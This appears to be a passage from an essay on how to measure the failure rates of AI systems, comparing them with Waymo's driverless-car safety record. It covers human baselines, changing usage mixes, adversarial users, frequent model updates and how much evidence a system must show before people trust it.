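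The airline also needs a human baseline. It could have its staff decide a sample of the same requests, then ask a reviewer to mark all the decisions without knowing who made them. The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. Waymo's cars have similar injury rates in Los Angeles and San Francisco, but they had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco. The difference is mostly because the human rate is nearly three times as high in San Francisco.

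Some researchers dislike comparing AI with people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that calls for evaluating AI without asking whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. Ernest Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, notes that a new technology often transforms a process instead of simply taking over a person's part in it. For example, an airline assistant that answers at once might prompt many more people to ask for refunds. A human baseline still helps an airline choose between the assistant and its staff, as long as the airline also watches for such changes.

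### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Driving has a natural unit, the mile, and a serious crash means much the same thing everywhere. General AI systems have no such unit, and what counts as a serious failure varies from one use to another. Suppose an assistant writes only contracts and birthday poems, and gets 10% of the contracts and 0.1% of the poems wrong. If contracts fall from half of its requests to a tenth, its overall failure rate falls from about 5% to about 1%, even though its contracts are no better. The developer could publish a separate rate for each kind of request, but users keep finding new uses that nobody has measured.

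Users may also try to make the system fail. Other drivers rarely try to make a driverless car crash, although Kalra and Paddock mention the risk of cyberattacks. Someone who finds wording that gets around a chatbot's rules can post it online, and thousands of people can use it the same day. The failure rate then rises even though the model hasn't changed, so a clean record from before the post is weak evidence of how reliable the system will be afterward.

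The third difficulty is that developers often replace their models. By the time Jones and Bergen ran their fifteen-minute games, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, the model that produced their 73% result. Mitropolsky and colleagues warn that later updates to their nine models could change the results of a repeat experiment. Opus 4.6, one of the nine, had at least two successors by that summer.

Suppose a firm uses each model for four months and gives an agent one week-long job at a time. It will see about 17 jobs before the next model arrives. Even if all 17 go well, the upper limit on the failure rate is 16%. A hundred firms that pooled their records could bring the limit below 0.2%, but only if they used the same configuration for similar jobs.

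Waymo decides whether each new release of its driving software is safe enough before putting it on the road. It bases that decision on a written argument and test results, which it calls a safety case, and later checks the decision against the crash record. Its 271 million miles combine different releases, so they are a good guide to the current release only if it is at least about as safe as the earlier ones. The same is true of an AI assistant's past record, but language models may change much more from one version to the next.

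When a firm updates a model, some of its old evidence can still be useful. The firm can keep using the old model for most of the work while the new one handles a small share, and a developer can replay real conversations before release. The firm could also adapt the test by Mitropolsky and colleagues and check whether a judge can tell the new model's work from the old one's. If the judge can't, the old record is probably still some guide to common failures, but a few dozen comparisons would miss rare ones. Even if no single update seemed to change much, several could leave the firm with a model quite unlike the one it first tested. Under the strictest standard for a pass, when model A passed for B and B passed for C, A passed for C less than 60% of the time.

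### People don't have to prove this

It may seem unfair to require 3,000 runs without an error from a machine when we don't require this of people. A teenager can get a driving licence after one short test, and an accountant can get a job after an interview and some exams.

One reason for the difference is that human tests, such as job interviews, rely on the assumption that everyone who takes them has the basic features of human intelligence, as Davis points out. A driving examiner doesn't check whether a learner can tell a plastic bag from a child. There are also records of how people who passed the driving test went on to drive, over trillions of miles, but there are no such records for a new kind of machine.

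The amount of evidence needed also depends on how much the system will be used. Waymo (2026) equates its first 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving. A system that will do the work of thousands of people, with the same faults in every copy, needs more evidence than any one of those people would.

People also have to keep showing that they are competent after they qualify. A new accountant usually has a supervisor who checks her work, and she can lose her job or her licence if she makes serious mistakes. Her record remains a useful guide to her future work because she will be largely the same person next year, though even people change.

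The objection is right that demanding proof in advance can do harm. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its cars, then driving over 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If regulators had insisted on 8.8 billion miles of testing first, those crashes would probably have happened. An AI system that is clearly better than the available alternative can be worth using before anyone knows its exact failure rate. Its users can start it on a limited job, have somebody check its work, and give it more to do as its record grows.
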